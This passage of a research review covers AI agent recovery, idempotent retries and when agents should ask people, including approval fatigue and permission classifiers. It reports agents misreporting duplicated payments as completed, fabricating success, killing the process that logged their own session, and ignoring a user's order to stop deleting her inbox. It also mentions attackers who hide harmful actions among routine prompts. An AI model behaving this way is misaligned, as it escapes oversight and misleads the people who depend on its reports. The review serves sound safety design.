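Restoring a checkpoint only undoes changes to what the checkpoint saved. AgentRewind's checkpoints cover the working folder, so going back doesn't cancel a payment, unsend a message or recover data deleted from an outside service. It can also erase the agent's only record of these actions. For example, an agent might pay invoice 114 at step 10, damage a spreadsheet at step 14 and return to step 9. The invoice is still paid, but the agent's history now ends before the payment, so the agent may pay it again.

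Many services prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label attached to a request. The service carries out requests with the same key only once. But as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent writes its request from scratch each time, and the wording may change. If software calculates the key from the text, "Invoice 114, March" and "March invoice no. 114" get different keys and the service pays twice. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of five agent frameworks that Wang and colleagues cite, produced a double payment after a restore.

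Retrying a single step carries the same risk. If the reply to a payment request is lost, the agent gets a timeout even though the payment went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two small models and a rule that retried any failed call up to three times. The rule duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials.

Stronger models usually check before they resend. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. When a request had gone through but its reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. The rate rose to 56% when the first request was delayed and arrived later, and to 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

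Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. After a payment request times out, an agent that checks and finds no payment can't tell whether the request was lost or is still on its way. To be sure of completing the task, it must resend the request in either case, which risks a duplicate payment unless it first waits longer than the longest possible delay. In simulations with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of episodes.

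When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it on the retry. The harness could prevent these duplicates by assigning one key to each intended action and reusing it on every retry, even if the agent rewords the request.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The harness therefore needs its own log of outside effects, kept through every restore, to identify which actions the agent must not repeat and which need compensation. Compensation has limits, because a refund can fail, and a customer who gets one has still been charged. It also can't recreate deleted data if no copy exists.

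### How long to keep trying

Successful recoveries on Terminal-Bench took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit their repair attempts, but they did not test a limit. Failed recoveries would tend to be longer even if extra effort were worthwhile, because they can continue until the run ends instead of stopping when a repair works. A limit of five steps would interrupt nearly half of the recoveries that succeeded.

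The 50 stuck runs provide better evidence for switching to a different type of repair after a set number of failures. After five failures on the same requirement, going back to an earlier state rescued far more runs than continuing to repair from the same state. The experiment did not test whether switching after three or ten failures would work better.

Restores also need a limit, because an agent can keep returning to the same point and failing in the same way. Yu and colleagues set a maximum per run, and their system used about one restore per task on the science tasks. An earlier method used about three. With DeepSeek-V3, that method succeeded less often than an agent with no recovery system (53.5% versus 67.9%). The two methods also differ in other ways, and no experiment varied only the maximum.

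If these attempts fail, ending the run at least saves the steps that most agents waste after lock-in. The final report should list the unmet requirements and the external effects that have not been reversed. Agents often fabricate success at this stage, so the harness should take that list from its tests and its own log, not from the agent's account.

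## When an agent should stop and ask a person

A person can stop an irreversible command before it runs, or supply a fact that the agent cannot look up. But every question takes the person's time, and a long series of questions makes careless answers more likely.

### What a question has to be worth

An agent should ask when

p · L · q > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, q is the chance that the person would prevent that loss, and c is the loss from interrupting them. Two invented cases show how these terms affect whether the agent should ask.

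| | Delete a folder of results | Edit a file that has a saved version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Loss if it is | $5,000 to recompute the results | $2 to undo the edit |
| Chance that the person prevents the loss | 80% | 80% |
| Expected saving from asking | $80 | $0.32 |
| Cost of interrupting | $5 | $5 |
| Decision | Ask | Continue |

The agent should ask a person about the deletion but not the edit, even though it is ten times as likely to be wrong about the edit. Under these assumptions, asking about the deletion is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.125%. Asking about the edit is never worthwhile, because even a certain mistake would do less harm than the interruption. An alarm based on uncertainty alone would stop the agent before the edit and let the deletion proceed.

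The agent can also lower L by copying the folder before deleting it. A mistake would then take a few minutes to fix instead of costing $5,000, so the agent would no longer need to ask.

For missing information, p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, and q is the chance that the person knows the answer. The rule leaves out the harm done when a person blocks a correct action. This harm counts against asking, just as disruption counts against other interventions. The rule also assumes the agent has a reasonable estimate of p, which it lacks when it is confidently wrong.

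Agents also seem to be poor at noticing when an action is risky. Most of the 65 unsafe actions in the safety audit by Rahman and colleagues were irreversible, yet the agent never acknowledged any risk in 97% of the 65. An agent that asked only when it saw a risk would have stopped to ask in only about two cases. Many of these actions came late in long runs, when an agent was clearing files or freeing resources to keep going. One agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and the run still counted as solved.

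The tasks required none of the 65 unsafe actions, so the best response would usually have been to find another way, not to ask for permission. The count is approximate because the two language models that judged the runs disagreed more on safety than on anything else. The 2,518 runs contain about 78,000 steps, so roughly one step in 1,200 was unsafe. A person who approved every step would have had to stay alert through all the safe ones.

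### Lists, counts and calibrated options

The simplest trigger for asking a person is a fixed list of actions that always need approval. It relies on the type of action, so it works even when the agent is confident. But an agent can easily get around a list of command patterns by accident. In the audit, a pattern search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

A list of actions that require a person's approval can name consequences, such as spending money, instead of specific commands. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. One group approved or refused every action, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set a standing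 rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% when people reviewed each action and 54% when the model did. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved most of what came up. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, so reducing prompts doesn't guarantee closer attention. The three designs differed in several ways, and it's unclear from the experiment which of these caused the gap in protection.

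The harness also has to enforce the list. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

An agent can also ask for help after a set number of failed attempts. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent that asks an expert after more than three consecutive failures, where a failure means running out of steps on a sub-task. For example, the agent might try to mine stone without a pickaxe, or search the surface for stone when it should dig down. A second model, trained to question the expert and turn loose advice into a plan, handles the conversation. The paper reports that success rose by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on hard ones, where the unaided agent succeeded 10% of the time.

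A count works when failures are visible. It would not have helped in the website run, where no error appeared until step 23, and it can't prevent a deletion that succeeds on the first try.

In KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, a model lists possible next actions with a probability for each, and the system discards those below a cut-off. If more than one action remains, the robot asks a person for help. Developers use practice cases to set the cut-off so that the system keeps the correct action at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

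Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and an agent has to report an "average". If it gives the mean a probability of 0.55, the median 0.38 and the mode 0.07, only the mean and median are above the cut-off, so it asks the user which of the two they want. The 90% guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the practice cases. The method also needs a short list of distinct options, which an agent working in a terminal rarely has, and it applies the same cut-off to harmless and dangerous choices.

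### Agents that decide for themselves

Most current agents can ask a question whenever they choose. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they use this ability on 300 database and software tasks. Annotators removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task. In one, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told what counts as quick. The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions about one of these gaps.

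Agents usually had to start working before they could find the gaps. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. A single round of questions at the start would therefore have missed most of them.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

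| Model | Database: all information | Database: must ask | Database: gaps found | Software: all information | Software: must ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Success falls so steeply partly because the benchmark requires an agent to fill every gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in 14% of attempts. Gaps do less harm in ordinary tasks, because many tasks have at most one and the agent can sometimes guess correctly. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may ask better questions.

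The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked broad questions about databases, and only 36% of those questions concerned information that was actually missing. Claude often noticed the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Better uncertainty signals would therefore help the GPT models more than Claude, which had already written down its doubts.

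Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On the per-question points alone, asking raises the expected score if the chance of hitting a real gap is above 25%. Both the questions and the success rate improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, though each test had only 30 tasks. The reward also gives every gap the same weight, which suits a benchmark where missing any gap makes the task fail, but not work where some guesses are harmless.

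A separate model could decide when to call for help, but it might do so too readily. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four language models each watched a simulated student solve problems and could step in once. They stepped in 90% of the time, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. People given the same job on a set of brain teasers stepped in less often and later.

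When the models could see the whole solution and whether it was correct, they stepped in on fewer than 3% of the problems that the student had solved. So they could recognise work that needed no help once they knew the result, but stepped in too readily while the student was still working. Telling them to step in only when necessary made little difference. A monitor that alerts a person at the first sign of trouble could have the same fault, although supervising an agent is different from tutoring. Agents in HiL-Bench had roughly the opposite fault, asking too few questions about their own work.

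### When an answer still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an answer helps an agent at different points in a run. The researchers removed one kind of information from a task, then supplied it at a chosen point whether or not the agent had asked. The percentages below are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. Each row covers 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

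| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input data, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input data, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
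| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, a person's answer to a question about the goal loses most of its value by 30% of the way through a run. Those runs take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark is the first or second action, and the agent has to settle the goal within its first couple of actions.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound on the value of an answer at time t:

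value(t) ≤ value(0) · (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, so C(t) rises quickly when the goal is missing. Fewer actions depend on input data, and the agent may find some of that data by exploring.

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is often false for code. That may be why late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents given even the latest answers did 12 to 25 points better than agents given none. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The clearest support for that claim is the fall from 33% to 25% for input data on MCP-Atlas, a difference of about two cases in 28. Late answers do waste work. In code repair, the number of actions that a fully informed agent would not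 have taken rose from 0.7 with the earliest answers to 10.4 with the latest.

Agents tended to ask questions late in 300 runs of simulated office work where they chose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude still succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% versus 3%), which could be because it asked better questions or was better at the tasks.

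### Several agents and one person

Whether an agent should ask also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't need that information. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

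An agent with no other work left needs two limits on failed searches, one for when to ask a person and one for when to stop searching while it waits for a reply.

Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If g is the initial chance that they do, and f is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, then the chance of success after k failures is

s(k) = g · f · (1 − f)^k / (1 − g + g · (1 − f)^k)

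While the agent waits, another search is worthwhile if

s(k) · (h + w/a) > e

A successful search saves the person's time to answer, which costs h, and the remaining delay, which costs w per period. The person is free in any period with probability a, so the expected wait is 1/a periods. Each search costs e. In the paper's example, g = 0.6, f = 0.5, h = w = 1, a = 0.5 and e = 0.1.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving | Search again at a cost of 0.1? |
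|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | No |

When an agent should ask depends on the penalty assigned to notifying the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At 3, it should ask after one failed search, and at 8, after three failed searches. At an extreme penalty of 60, it should search six times before asking, which is more than it would search if it had already asked.

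An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can work while it waits. Suppose a purchasing agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has prices to compare, it should ask the manager straight away and compare them in the meantime. If it has nothing else to do, it should look for the answer in old orders before asking. In one example, one extra unit of other work raised the chance from 50% to 75% that the person had to answer, so an agent that asks few questions isn't necessarily well run.

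A person answering questions from several agents shouldn't always take the most urgent one first. Suppose the answer for an urgent task is probably in the records, the answer for a second task probably isn't, and the answer for a third certainly isn't. If only the first two tasks are waiting, the person should answer the urgent question first. If the third is waiting too, it can be better to answer the second question while the agent on the urgent task searches the records, because if the search succeeds, the person can answer the third question next.

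One policy for deciding when an agent should ask a person estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. The model assumes that agents know the odds of finding an answer and that the person always answers correctly, no matter how many questions that person has already answered.

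### How approval becomes a habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command or file change unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

The best measurement of how often people refuse dangerous commands comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

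The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and its announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocks. That share matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

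Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of fatigue, because even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if unsafe commands were as rare as in the audit by Rahman and colleagues. However, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

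In the rule for asking, fatigue lowers q, the share of errors the reviewer catches. In the deletion example, a question saves an expected $80 when q is 80%, $13.60 when it is 13.6%, and only $5, the cost of the interruption, when it is 5%. Besides taking a few seconds to answer, an unnecessary prompt therefore makes the next important one less effective.

In theory, asking a person more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then gradually gets worse until they catch only 20%. When the system sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and nobody has fitted such a curve to real reviewers of agents. An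 attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many routine requests.

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to move from approving each action to watching the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users, with 750 sessions, did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

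On complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Claude classified these sessions, and the figures don't measure whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

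They also describe the arrangement before August 2026, when Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on most plans. A session returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, a count of failures similar to the Minecraft system's. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If agents asked a person only before irreversible actions, the number of questions would be manageable. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 100 calls would prompt about one question. Microsoft has argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

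### What the reviewer needs to see

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

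A typical prompt for the deletion might show only "rm -rf /data/run7". A more useful one would state that the command permanently deletes 41 gigabytes of results that changed an hour ago, that no backup exists, and that the agent is trying to free disk space. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

The harness should read these facts from the file system, because the agent may wrongly believe that a backup exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also cites a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers could plant harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers.

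People may also review plans more closely than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission requests. Plans are more open to disagreement, which must explain part of this gap. But a plan also shows the purpose of the work, and a reviewer can correct the plan before the agent has built anything on it.

Sometimes a person needs to do more than approve or reject an agent's action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one mode for simple confirmation and another that returns control to the person, who can change the details of the action or add context before it runs.

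### Picking up the work again

After a person answers, the agent has to fit the new information into a half-finished task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 web tasks by sending the agent a message 60% of the way through. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail. The user started these interruptions, so the test covers how the agent uses new information but not how it decides when to ask.

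Most agents that adapted successfully did so within about ten actions. After a message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. The extra 20 actions made little difference, so an agent still struggling well after a person answers may need another kind of help.

The message rarely caused a run to fail. When it added requirements, each of the six models failed one to five tasks that it had completed without the message, and completed 27 to 70 that it had otherwise failed. This comparison favours interruption because the message contained information the model needed for the task. A question that brings no new information would have the same drawbacks without this benefit.

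An agent also needs a plan for when nobody replies. Without one, it may wait until the run ends, as the agent that renamed its chat account did. A safer approach, from the model by Hanzhao Wang and colleagues, is to continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer, keep looking for the information while that is worthwhile, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. If only an irreversible action remains, the agent should leave it undone and report what it still needs.
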